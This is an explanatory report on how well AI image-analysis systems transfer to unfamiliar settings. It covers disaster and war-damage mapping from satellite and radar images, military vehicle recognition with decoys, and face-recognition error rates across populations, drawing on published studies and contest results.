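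The organizers ranked teams by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. A building that the software reports counts as correct only if its damage label is right and its outline overlaps the true one closely enough. Overlap is the area that the two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. If the software draws a house of 10 by 10 meters two meters too far east, for instance, the overlap is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. A scoring program works down the list of reported buildings from the most to the least confident. Along the way, the share of real buildings found rises, and precision, the share of reported buildings that are correct, usually drops. Average precision is the average of precision over the whole process. The mAP averages this again over the three damage labels and over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. An mAP of 0.5 is a fairly good score on this strict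 scale and doesn't mean that half the buildings were right.

The team with the best score on familiar events, 0.513, scored 0.069 on the two new disasters, a fall of 86%. The winner of the final scored 0.182 and the runner-up 0.181. Every team ranked in both phases did worse on the new disasters. The rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer who chose the leader on familiar events would have got a much worse product than the best one available.

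The runner-up's developers had some warning of this. Their model scored an mAP of 0.267 in the usual kind of test, on other images from familiar events, but only 0.148 on events they had kept out of training. The second score was much closer to the 0.181 they eventually received. It was a less reliable guide to results on individual labels. The model recognized almost no damaged buildings in the team's test on unfamiliar events, yet in the final every leading team scored highest on the "damaged" label.

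That reversal was partly due to label shift, a difference in how common each class of damage was in the two disasters. In the wildfire, 65% of the buildings in the test images were destroyed, while in the hurricane 55% were damaged but standing. Average precision, like ordinary precision, depends on how common each class is.

The winning team prepared for such differences with software that first identified the type of disaster and then adjusted its thresholds. For a wildfire, it lowered the threshold for calling a building destroyed and raised the one for calling it damaged. The team also ran its model on the unlabeled test images, kept the predictions that were confident and consistent with the type of disaster, and trained on them as if they were correct. These steps, along with combining several models, raised its score on the unseen events from 0.110 to 0.182. It was the only ranked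 entry to exceed 0.1 on the wildfire. Training a model on its own predictions may reinforce its mistakes, and the contest didn't measure how often that happened.

Two events are a small sample, and the order might have changed again with a different pair. The new images also differed from the training images in sensor, season and geography, so the result reflects the combined effect of several changes, as it would in a move between wars. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the organizers had already aligned the images. In an earlier trial on a Japanese earthquake, the better automatic methods still left the radar image more than nine meters out of place, about the width of a house.

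### The same images outside a competition

*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the contest's dataset, had already compared seven model designs on the 14 events in three ways. In the first, the models trained on some images from every event and were tested on others. In the second, called zero-shot, the models had no labeled images from the test event. In the third, called one-shot, developers added one labeled pair of before-and-after images for training and another for choosing between versions of the model.

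The table gives mean intersection over union (mIoU), in percent, averaged over the 14 events. Intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the software and the true map assign to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average over the four classes, which are background, intact, damaged and destroyed. Open ground fills most of each image, so a map that showed no buildings at all might still score around 20%.

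| Design | Familiar event | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DamageFormer | 52.3 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| ChangeMamba | 51.4 | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| ChangeOS | 50.7 | 37.6 | 40.5 |
| SiamCRNN | 50.2 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| SiamAttnUNet | 49.1 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| UNet | 48.7 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 47.7 | 35.6 | 38.8 |

Without labeled images from the event, every design lost between 12 and 15 points. The order changed less than in the contest. The rank correlation is about 0.75 between the first two columns and about 0.9 between the first and third. The leader on familiar events dropped to fourth in the zero-shot test, but it was only two points behind the new leader. These correlations are rough, because there are only seven designs and the differences are so small, but they suggest that the images alone don't fully explain why the contest's ranking changed so much.

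The averages also hide large differences between events. The data include two volcanic eruptions, at Goma in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and on La Palma in the Canary Islands. On familiar images, the designs scored about 60% on both. In the zero-shot test, they scored 55% to 60% at Goma but only 30% to 34% on La Palma, even though the training data for the La Palma test included the Goma eruption. A shared label such as "volcano" is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will transfer, and the same may be true of "high-intensity war".

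A single labeled pair for training and another for checking raised the averages by between 2.6 and 5 points. Five established methods that adapt a model using unlabeled images of the new event achieved much less. The best of them added 0.7 points to DeepLabV3+'s score and the worst subtracted 2.4, while the two labeled pairs added 3.2. The gain from labeling is encouraging for buyers, because an analyst can quickly label a few images of a new theater. But it recovers only part of the loss, and the score fell in some combinations of design and event.

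### Why one ranking held and the other changed

The results from the land-use images and the BRIGHT Challenge are compatible because the test images differed from the training data in different ways. The land-use test used images of the same five regions as the training data, taken a few years later, and the software had to give each image one label. The challenge's final combined a new disaster, a new place and new imaging conditions, and the software had to outline and grade every building.

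The radar images help explain why the second change was so hard. Chen and colleagues compared the brightness of intact, damaged and destroyed buildings and found that the patterns varied between events, even between two disasters of the same type. Building materials, street layout and radar angle may contribute. A brightness threshold that separates damaged from destroyed buildings in one city can misclassify them in another.

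Models may also rely on a building's surroundings. At Goma, one of the designs responded strongly to lava-covered ground when it labeled buildings as destroyed. This cue is useful after an eruption, because a house under lava is certainly destroyed, but not after an explosion, which can destroy one house and leave the next intact. A model can use such a cue to score well on familiar events while learning little about what a destroyed building looks like.

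Adapting models to the new events may also have changed the order. Miller and colleagues point out that a model can rise above the line if its earlier training contained information about the shift. The winning team gave its model such information by training it on unlabeled images of the two new disasters. A score on familiar events can't show how well a team will adapt its model to unfamiliar ones.

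Repeated tuning against one test may also have distorted the ranking at home. A team learns a little about the hidden answers from each score and can keep the changes that happen to fit them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. By 2024 its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had overfitted to them. Teams in the BRIGHT Challenge could submit up to 20 times a day, and Chen and colleagues consider some overfitting unavoidable.

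Tuning of this kind probably explains more of the change in ranking than of the general fall in scores. The 157 participants made 1,289 submissions, or about eight each, though the leaders may have made many more. The organizers' baseline model, which used standard settings, fell from 0.184 to 0.021. That 89% drop was slightly larger than the home leader's, so even a team that had never looked at the leaderboard should have expected a large drop.

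Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) linked types of building to particular regions in the land-use data, so that a model could use the region as a shortcut. They also applied label noise with a probability of 50%, then trained more than 400 models. Among the models that had memorized every label, including the wrong ones, those that did better at home did worse elsewhere. When the labels were clean, models that did better at home also did better elsewhere, even with the shortcuts. The relation was also positive, though weaker, when models trained on noisy labels but stopped before they had memorized them.

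In a simplified version with artificial data, adding more examples raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on unfamiliar data, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. This matters for combat footage, which sellers advertise by the million frames. But a 50% error rate is extreme. Experts assigned the BRIGHT labels by judging damage by eye, and these labels surely contain errors, but probably far fewer. The rank correlation in the challenge was also still weakly positive, not negative. Label errors may have contributed to the result, but nobody has shown that they did.

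Developers face the same difficulty when choosing between versions of a single model. They save a model many times during training and normally keep the version that scores best on familiar events. In the zero-shot tests on the BRIGHT dataset, that version often performed much worse on the new event than the best version did. One labeled pair of images from the event narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

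A home ranking is therefore easier to trust for some purchases than for others. The land-use test resembles the choice an army faces when it compares versions of one supplier's detector for use next year against the same opponent in the same region. An army in East Asia comparing rival products that their makers spent years refining in Ukraine faces a situation closer to the BRIGHT Challenge. The product that did best in Ukraine may still be a good choice, but its lead there is weak evidence of that.

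### Predicting performance without labels

Labeled images from a new theater are expensive or, before a war begins, impossible to get. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict a model's performance there from unlabeled images or from the location alone. The method of Garg and colleagues uses the model's confidence, another uses the agreement between models, and a third uses the distance between regions.

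The first method builds on the line that Miller and colleagues found. Plotting that line requires correct answers for the new place, but checking how often two models give the same answer doesn't. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow a line with the same slope and height. Suppose that pairs of models which agree on 90% of images at home agree on only 75% in the new theater. A model that is right on 90% of images at home should then be right on about 75% there. If the agreement figures don't form a line, accuracy probably doesn't either, as happened with the tissue slides, and the analyst has reason not to use the method.

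The method needs several models that make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange when they all start from the same large pretrained network. The paper compares three ways to make the models differ: starting the last layer from different random values, changing the order of the training data, and using different subsets of the data. Only the random starting values worked reliably. With the other two, the models agreed too much in the new setting, so the estimates were too optimistic. In a test with artificially degraded photographs, the average error of the estimates was about 15% with random last layers and more than 35% with either alternative.

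For a buyer, the main weakness is that models can agree and still be wrong. If every product on the market learned from footage of the same war, all of them may mistake the same local truck for a missile launcher. The buyer would then get no warning of the error unless the products differed enough for some of them to avoid it.

The second approach measures how different two regions are. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, took land-use images from 25 countries and ignored the dates. For each pair of countries, they trained one model on the first and another on the second, then tested both on the second. Because both models are tested on the same images, the difference in their scores shows how much performance is lost by training elsewhere. The researchers then looked for a measure of distance that would predict this loss.

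Their measure uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here it matches each image in the first country to images in the second. The difference can be calculated from the images or from their coordinates. With coordinates, a pretrained network converts latitude and longitude into a description of what such places tend to look like, so an analyst needs no images of the target.

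On the land-use images, the coordinate-based version had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the loss in accuracy. The correlation was weaker, about 0.33, on photographs of household objects. Distance in kilometers was the worst predictor overall. Distant countries can look alike from above, and neighboring ones can differ in climate, farming and building style, so an army shouldn't assume that a system's record in a neighboring country is more relevant than its record on another continent.

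A correlation of 0.65 is strong enough to sort possible theaters into likely easier and harder ones, or to decide where to collect images first, but too weak to predict whether a detector will find 70% of targets or 40%. The measure compares countries, so it can't show which of two systems will perform better. Like the confidence-based method, it also can't detect a concept shift that doesn't show up in the images or the location.

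In their review of research on damage mapping, Cioppa and colleagues conclude that developers still can't predict or guarantee performance on new data. They cite an experiment by Piérard and colleagues, which found that ranking image-analysis methods in new settings is "far from being an easy or solved problem". They advise accepting a margin of error and, where possible, testing on images that an independent body has never shown to any developer, though they note that such images are expensive to collect and label.

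### Disasters compared with wars

The BRIGHT dataset includes one war, with images of Ukraine from 2022. The seven designs scored between 41% and 47% on familiar images from Ukraine, between 32% and 36% in the zero-shot test, and between 36% and 39% with the labeled pairs. The loss is similar to the average for all the events, so these figures don't suggest that war damage is a special case. But this is a single event with few destroyed buildings, which the models recognized poorly even on familiar images.

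War differs from natural disaster in ways that could make transfer harder. A flood or lava flow covers a continuous area, and its traces on the ground help a model predict what happened to the houses. A shell or guided bomb may hit one building in a street, so the surroundings provide less evidence of damage. A hurricane also passes in a day or two, which leaves a clear "before" and "after". In a long war, people repair buildings, clear rubble and put up fortifications between attacks, so the earlier photograph gradually goes out of date.

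Buildings also stay in place, while military vehicles move and their crews adapt to the software, so accuracy would probably fall more against them than it does after a disaster.

After a disaster, rescuers need a damage map within hours, before anyone can label many images of the event. But a war may last for months or years, long enough to label images from the new theater and retrain the system, provided that the army can survive the early mistakes and records them.

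## Experiments on war damage and military vehicles

The BRIGHT dataset covers 14 events but only one war, so it can't be used to test how software trained on one war performs in another. Other researchers have worked with satellite images from Ukraine, Gaza, Syria, Iraq and Sudan. Most of them trained and tested software within a single war, but a few trained it on natural disasters and tested it on a war, trained it on one city and tested it on another, or worked across several wars. Far more public evidence of this kind exists for damaged buildings than for military vehicles.

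### Disaster software in Mariupol

*Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether neural networks trained on natural disasters could grade war damage in Mariupol, Ukraine. It used four networks from the winning entry in xView2, a damage-mapping contest promoted by the US Defense Department. The networks had been trained on xBD, a collection of more than 800,000 labeled buildings from 19 disasters around the world.

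The researchers compared a satellite photograph from July 2021 with one from August 2022, both sharp enough to show details half a meter across. They labeled 6,310 buildings in the worst-hit 16 square kilometers. The labels for 2,405 of these came from United Nations analysts, and civil engineers graded the other 3,905 from the photographs. A public map supplied the building outlines, so the networks only had to grade the damage. The harder version of the test had three grades: undamaged, moderately damaged, and severely damaged or destroyed.

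The researchers first tested each network zero-shot, with no training on Mariupol. They then divided the area into quarters, retrained the network on three and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested it on every quarter. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Network | Overall, zero-shot | Overall, retrained | Moderate damage, zero-shot | Moderate damage, retrained | Severe or destroyed, zero-shot | Severe or destroyed, retrained |
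|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38 | 59 | 31 | 72 | 44 | 54 |
| DualPathNet | 39 | 55 | 32 | 72 | 43 | 56 |
| SENet | 43 | 42 | 42 | 67 | 46 | 32 |
| SEResNeXt | 47 | 46 | 42 | 70 | 49 | 30 |

Recognition of moderate damage transferred worst and gained most from retraining. Risso and colleagues attribute this to differences between war damage and disaster damage. Another possible reason is that xBD grades damage as "minor" or "major", while the Mariupol labels use "moderate" and "severe", so a network could detect damage to a house and still give it the wrong grade. When the researchers tested only whether the networks could tell damaged buildings from undamaged ones, the zero-shot scores rose to 56–60%, and the best network reached 69% after retraining.

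Retraining didn't help every network. SENet and SEResNeXt each lost a point overall, which is too little to mean much, especially as the simple averages of their three class scores rose. But both became much better at recognizing moderate damage and much worse at recognizing severe damage. SENet is the largest of the four networks, and the researchers suspect it overfitted to a small set of local images.

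The two networks with the best zero-shot scores had the worst scores after retraining. An army that plans to retrain a product on local images should therefore compare the candidates after retraining, since the one that scores best on delivery may not be the best once retrained.

However, ResNet's 59% is not evidence of transfer, because the test quarter came from the same two photographs as the training quarters and shared their building styles, weapons and labelers. The retrained network might do as badly in Gaza as the original one did in Mariupol. Only the zero-shot scores measure performance in a new place, and they combine the effects of a new kind of damage, a new city and a different satellite.

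In a further experiment, ResNet scored 59% with the disaster training and 56% when trained on the Mariupol images alone. Training on hundreds of thousands of buildings from other places thus added three points, while flipping, rotating and recoloring the local images to create more variety added five. The result comes from one network in one city, but it suggests that a few thousand local labels can matter more than a much larger number from elsewhere.

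### Six cities in one Syrian war

In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find destroyed buildings in Aleppo and later added five more Syrian cities. They cut satellite photographs into small squares and compared each square with the same spot before the fighting. The researchers had 22 wartime photographs of Aleppo, but UN analysts had marked destroyed buildings there on only four dates. To fill the gaps, they assumed that a destroyed building stayed destroyed and that an intact one had been intact earlier. The six cities together yielded about 2.2 million labeled squares, about 45,000 of which showed destruction.

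A second model then adjusted each square's score based on neighboring squares and the same square on other dates. Shelling tends to hit buildings close together, and rubble usually stays in place during a war, so a lone alert that doesn't recur in the next photograph is probably false.

The study reports results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen destroyed square a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Across the six cities the AUC was 0.91, with a low of 0.80 in Deir ez-Zor.

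AUC doesn't depend on how common destruction is, but precision does. The table shows average precision, first on test sets with equal numbers of destroyed and intact squares, then on sets with the real proportions.

| City | Share of squares destroyed | Average precision, equal numbers | Average precision, real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homs | 8% | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hama | 4% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
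| Deir ez-Zor | 3% | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Aleppo | 2% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Raqqa | 2% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Daraa | 1% | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Mueller and colleagues warn that scores from artificially balanced tests can give policymakers inflated expectations. Hama had half as much destruction as Homs but higher precision, so factors other than the rarity of destruction also made some cities in the table harder than others.

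The researchers trained and tested their method on the same six Syrian cities, and Aleppo supplied nearly three quarters of the labeled squares. They kept 30% of locations for testing, so a test square in Raqqa could lie beside a training square. They conclude that the method generalizes well across Syrian cities, but their test measures how well it performs at new locations in cities included in the training data.

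*Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) describes a stricter test from the 2021 version of the Syrian study, in which a model trained on Aleppo alone did much worse. Its average AUC in the other cities was about 0.7. In Raqqa it fell from 0.87 to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though both cities were in the same country and the same war.

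### Comparing a place with its own past

Ballinger's own method avoids learning what damage looks like. It uses free radar images from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission, and checks whether the echo from each spot has changed more than usual since the war began. A collapsed building reflects radar differently from a standing one, though the echo may become either stronger or weaker. The method calculates

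*t* = |*m₁* − *m₀*| ÷ √(*s₁*² ÷ *n₁* + *s₀*² ÷ *n₀*),

where *m* is the average echo, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of images. The subscript 0 stands for the period before the war and 1 for the period after it began.

Suppose the average echo of a house changes by 3 units between 30 images taken before and 5 taken after. If its echo normally varies by 1 unit, *t* is about 6.2, which is strong evidence of a real change. At a railway station, where the echo normally varies by 4 units because trains come and go, the same change gives a *t* of only about 1.6.

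The method compares each location with the same location before the damage, so a region's usual roofs and street layouts affect both sides of the comparison. It should therefore transfer to new regions more easily than a network trained to recognize ruins in one country. But it still needs a reasonably calm period before the damage. Ballinger had such a period for Ukraine and Gaza, where the fighting began abruptly, but not for the Syrian and Iraqi cities, and thinks this probably explains those cities' lower scores.

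The 2024 paper tested the method on 12 cities in four war zones, and AUCs ranged from 0.70 in Aleppo to 0.88 in Chernihiv. The software's page, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, reports a later extension of the test to 23 places and about 873,000 buildings. The table shows a selection.

| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremenchuk, Ukraine | 0.1% | 0.93 | 3% |
| Kharkiv, Ukraine | 0.9% | 0.84 | 30% |
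| Avdiivka, Ukraine | 9% | 0.67 | 28% |
| Rubizhne, Ukraine | 34% | 0.78 | 62% |
| Gaza | 57% | 0.83 | 70% |
| Mosul, Iraq | 12% | 0.75 | 35% |
| Aleppo, Syria | 27% | 0.72 | 46% |
| Raqqa, Syria | 45% | 0.76 | 63% |

Of the 23 places, Avdiivka has the lowest AUC and Kremenchuk the highest, and both are in Ukraine. The method's performance can therefore vary more between cities in one war than between wars, so a single figure for Ukraine would poorly predict its performance in Gaza or in another Ukrainian city.

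A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most alerts are correct. The method's AUC was highest in Kremenchuk, yet almost all its alerts there were false because hardly any buildings were damaged. False alarms are somewhat less harmful than their number suggests, because half of those in the 2024 tests lay within 31 meters of a damaged building. Such a map may identify the right street but the wrong house, which is accurate enough for planning a survey but not for deciding who gets compensation.

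Pooling cities can also inflate a method's score. The 2024 paper gives an AUC of 0.88 for Ukraine as a whole, but its eight Ukrainian cities average 0.80. The pooled score is probably higher because it partly reflects the method's ability to tell a ruined town from a nearly intact one, which is easier than telling damaged houses from intact ones on the same street.

### Learned models at home and away

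In Raqqa, the *t*-test had an AUC of about 0.76, well above the 0.58 of the network trained only on Aleppo, even though the network used much sharper photographs. The network reached 0.87 when its training data included Raqqa. The comparison is rough because one method graded buildings and the other graded squares. But two studies that ran learned and fixed methods on the same data also suggest that learning helps where local labels exist and can hurt where they don't.

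In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Sentinel-1 images and UN damage labels from Ukraine. At Ukrainian locations held out of training, it scored an F1 of 74.9%, against 68.4% for Ballinger's method, and an AUC of 0.81, against 0.76. They tested it only in Ukraine but expect it to adapt well to other regions if there is enough local data to adjust it. Even within Ukraine, the model misclassified farmland as damaged because it was trained only on settlements, and removing those errors required building outlines.

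Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series for Conflict-Related Urban Damage Mapping*, measured how a learned model performs without labels from the city where it is used. Using 75,825 buildings in seven Ukrainian cities, they combined the *t*-test with the change in a city's AlphaEarth description, a set of 64 numbers that a large pretrained model assigns to each spot on the ground every year.

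A small statistical model that learned how to combine the evidence had an average AUC of 0.686 when it trained and tested within the same city, but only 0.614 when it trained on the other cities. A fixed formula, 0.4 times the AlphaEarth change plus 0.6 times the *t*-test score, reached 0.676 without any training. The researchers chose it after comparing several formulas on the same seven cities, which gave it a slight advantage. The *t*-test alone required no such choice and scored 0.657, which was also higher than the learned model's score in unfamiliar cities.

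The study also shows that two programs with the same name and basic formula can perform quite differently, even in one city. Its AUC for the *t*-test in Irpin was 0.68, whereas Ballinger's page gives 0.84 for the same city and the same number of buildings. Ślesiński and colleagues noticed that their version seemed weaker than the published ones but didn't find out why. They used images from a single satellite orbit, while Ballinger combined several viewing directions.

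### Carrying a threshold from one place to another

A method that needs no training may still need local labels to set its threshold. Ballinger's 2024 paper chose a separate threshold for each city using that city's labels. A single threshold for all 12 cities gave an F1 of 0.52.

*Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a threshold set in one place can work less well in another. The method also uses Sentinel-1 and needs no training, but it looks for sudden drops in coherence, a measure of how closely two radar images of the same spot match. It can detect destruction from the first image after an attack, and new images arrive every 12 days. The researchers set their threshold using the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbor, then applied the method in central Mariupol.

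With the threshold chosen for Beirut, the method found 43% of the destroyed buildings in Mariupol with a precision of 80%, for an F1 of 0.56. With a threshold chosen for Mariupol, it found 62% with a precision of 69%, and F1 rose to 0.65. The Beirut threshold was too strict for Mariupol, but correcting it still left F1 below the 0.91 reached in Beirut. Racek and colleagues think the large buildings in Beirut's harbor were unusually easy to classify.

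The method's AUC was above 0.98 in both cities, so AUC alone would not have shown this drop. These AUCs are also not comparable with Ballinger's. Racek and colleagues took their examples of intact buildings in Mariupol from before the invasion, while Ballinger had to separate damaged from intact buildings during a war, with debris and fires nearby. There were also few labeled buildings, only 93 in Mariupol.

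The researchers then applied the Mariupol threshold to Gaza. For October 2023, they estimated that 1.6% of Gaza's buildings had been destroyed, compared with the UN's 0.8%. By late March 2024 their estimate was 10.7%, while the UN's figure for April 1 was 15.4%. The two series rose together, so the method followed the course of the war, but an aid agency that used the March estimate to budget for rebuilding would have been short by almost a third. Even matching totals would not have proved that the method identified the right buildings, since missed buildings and false alarms can cancel out.

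Sudan is a harder setting in some ways, because fewer labels exist and much of the destruction comes from fires in villages and markets. Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained a network on images of floods, burn scars, landslides and hurricanes, without any Sudanese labels. The network condenses each small image tile into 128 numbers. If a tile's numbers differ greatly before and after an incident, the software reports a possible fire. In five incidents around Khartoum and El Fasher in 2024, it had higher recall and F1 than three standard change-detection methods.

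That is encouraging for a move from disasters to a war, but Atwal and colleagues had to redesign the network for sharper images with fewer color bands and match the colors of the two satellites. They also chose places where observers had already reported fires. A monitoring service would mostly look at places where nothing had burned, so its precision could be much lower.

In *Changes in Gaza*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a network for damage assessment "across conflict zones", but the only war in their data is the one in Gaza. They trained and tested the network on images of Gaza and on two public datasets of general changes in land and buildings. Good results on these three datasets show that the design can learn several tasks, but not that a network trained on Gaza would work in Sudan or Ukraine.

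### Recognizing military vehicles

The methods that transferred best for buildings rely on an earlier image of the same place. Such an image helps much less with vehicles, because a tank that arrived this morning isn't in it, and a change in the radar echo shows only that something is there, not what it is. Software that identifies a vehicle has to learn what it looks like, and learning from appearance was the approach that lost the most accuracy between Aleppo and Raqqa.

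MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) has been the usual test for radar software of this kind for about three decades. The US military collected its images from the air in the 1990s. The standard public test uses ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Models train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks commonly identify about 99% of the test images correctly.

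The small difference in viewing angle makes the test easy. A radar image shows a dark shadow behind each vehicle. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the viewing angle. A tank 2.2 meters high casts a shadow of 7.2 meters at 17 degrees and 8.2 meters at 15 degrees, so the images look similar. At 30 degrees the shadow is only 3.8 meters long. The bright spots also change with the angle, because metal plates and corners reflect radar more strongly in some directions than in others.

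The background can also help a network identify a vehicle. Vehicles of one type often stood on the same patch of ground in the training and test images, so a network could learn the texture of the ground instead of the shape of the vehicle. Networks can identify vehicles in MSTAR images far more often than by chance even when the vehicles are blanked out and only the ground is left. Reliance on the background is also the danger in the earlier example of tanks on mud and tractors on tarmac, and more test images from the same site would not reveal it.

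ATRNet-STAR, a dataset that Chinese researchers released in 2025, makes such shortcuts harder to exploit. It has more than 190,000 radar images, roughly ten times as many as MSTAR, and covers 40 types of vehicle in several kinds of scene and from many angles. Some of its tests change one condition at a time, such as by training a network on one scene or radar band and testing it on another. Networks that do well when the training and test conditions match do worse when the scene, angle or sensor changes. Separate scores for each change are more useful to a buyer than one average, because the buyer can match them to the differences between two theaters. The vehicles are largely civilian, however, so performance may fall by a different amount for armored vehicles.

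In ordinary aerial photographs, the drone's height has a similar effect to the radar's viewing angle. With the same camera, a drone flying twice as high captures a tank in a quarter as many pixels. A detector that does well on low flights over Ukraine may therefore perform worse in a theater where air defenses force drones to fly higher, even if the tanks and terrain are the same.

### Hiding, decoys and secret test sets

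Military vehicles are harder than buildings to identify in satellite images because crews park them under trees, cover them with nets and set out dummies. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector finds 80 of 100 missile launchers and also raises 20 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. The opponent then adds 100 convincing decoys, and the detector flags 80 of them. It still finds 80% of the launchers, but its precision falls to 44%. If crews also hide half of the launchers and the detector finds only one in five of those, it finds 50 launchers in total and its precision falls to 33%.

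A convincing decoy is close to a concept shift, so more pictures of real launchers don't help. Developers need examples of the decoys, or another sensor that detects something the decoy lacks, such as engine heat, though opponents can then add a heater. The satellite studies of damage don't involve opponents who adapt in this way, and the standard MSTAR test doesn't measure how well a system copes with them.

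Decoys can also distort a system's combat record. If analysts label drone footage by eye and mistake a dummy launcher for a real one, the software gets credit for finding a launcher. Analysts discover the error only if someone inspects the wreck or another intelligence source exposes the dummy. A high score from a war with many decoys may therefore partly reflect mistakes that the software and the analysts shared.

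Armed forces and their suppliers hold private collections of images of enemy vehicles, often from sensors whose details are secret. Their systems may have been trained on far more varied images than ATRNet-STAR contains, or on a narrower set gathered in one war. Public experiments can't show which is true of a particular product, but a buyer with access to the system can test it using the same methods. The buyer can blank out the vehicles, change the scene and the viewing angle separately, and include decoys whose positions the testers know.

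## Face recognition measured across populations

Testers have run the same version of a face recognition program, at the same threshold, on photographs of people from different parts of the world and counted its errors for each group. This kind of comparison is missing for most military software. Armies have used face recognition in Gaza and Ukraine, but the test photographs come from visa offices, border posts and police stations, where governments hold millions of pictures of people whose identities they already know. The population is only one of the things that change between theaters, but these tests measure its effect with far more data than the experiments on buildings and vehicles had.

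### From a face to a match

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the largest tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how face recognition works. The software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that should be nearly the same for any two photographs of one person and clearly different for photographs of different people. To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their vectors and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

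Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, but usually not on photographs of the people it will later search for, so it has to apply what it learned about faces in general to new faces. The scores are not probabilities, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that each developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for one product, and often only for one version of it.

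The software can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that do. A missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold.

A small change in the scores can cause a large change in the false match rate. Suppose the scores of pairs of different people follow a bell curve in the source population. An operator who wants one false match in a million pairs sets the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average. In the target population, the vectors of strangers lie closer together, so the curve sits 0.86 standard deviations higher. The threshold is then 3.89 standard deviations above the average, and 50 pairs in a million exceed it. The rate rises fifty-fold because the threshold is far in the tail, where the curve drops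 steeply. With a threshold one standard deviation above the average, the same shift would raise the rate from 16% to 44%.

This is close to a covariate shift, since the correct answer for photographs of two different people is "no match" in every population. An operator could correct for it by setting a new threshold, but most systems use the same one for everyone. According to NIST, they usually can't adjust to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues criticize academic studies that set a separate threshold for each group to equalize false match rates, then compare only the missed matches. Such studies can't show the change in false matches that a real user would see.

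Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of people in the test. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, combined three of the best algorithms from a 2006 US government competition and found the threshold at which 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers would match. The threshold had to be higher when they counted only pairs of the same sex and race. A man and a woman are easy to tell apart, so a mixed crowd makes the software look better at recognizing individuals than it is. A threshold chosen at an international airport is likely to be too low for a town where most people share the same ancestry.

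### What causes each error

Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the example of poor lighting, which can underexpose dark-skinned faces or overexpose fair-skinned ones. A camera also records the faces of very tall or very short people at an angle unless it is adjusted for their height.

In the 2019 study, the groups with the most missed matches differed depending on the type of photograph. In American police photographs, which follow a standard for lighting and pose, missed matches were more common among Asian and American Indian people than among white and Black people. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, they were generally most common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

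False matches occur even between excellent photographs. NIST attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and adds that similarity scores for a group can be too high when the training data contained few of its members. The two causes are hard to separate, because a network trained on few West African faces may not have learned the features that distinguish them, and so may produce similar vectors for two different people.

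Better lighting and cameras can therefore reduce missed matches but won't fix a high false match rate. An army that moves a system to a new population and keeps the same cameras should watch mainly for false matches. If it also changes the cameras, it should expect both error rates to change.

### Algorithms from different regions

In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) tested whether software does better on faces from the region where its developers work. They combined the scores of five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea in the 2006 competition into an "East Asian" algorithm, and the scores of eight from France, Germany and the United States into a "Western" one. Both compared photographs taken under controlled lighting with photographs taken in places such as corridors. The test used about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and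 3.4 million pairs of white faces.

At the strict thresholds that security applications need, each algorithm was more accurate on faces from its own region, so the better choice between the two depended on the population.

A second experiment used only 80 pairs, which the researchers matched more carefully for age and sex, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. Both algorithms did better on white faces, but the difference was far larger for the Western algorithm. Twenty-six students who judged the same pairs tended to do better on faces of their own race, though their accuracy varied less between the two sets of faces than the algorithms' did.

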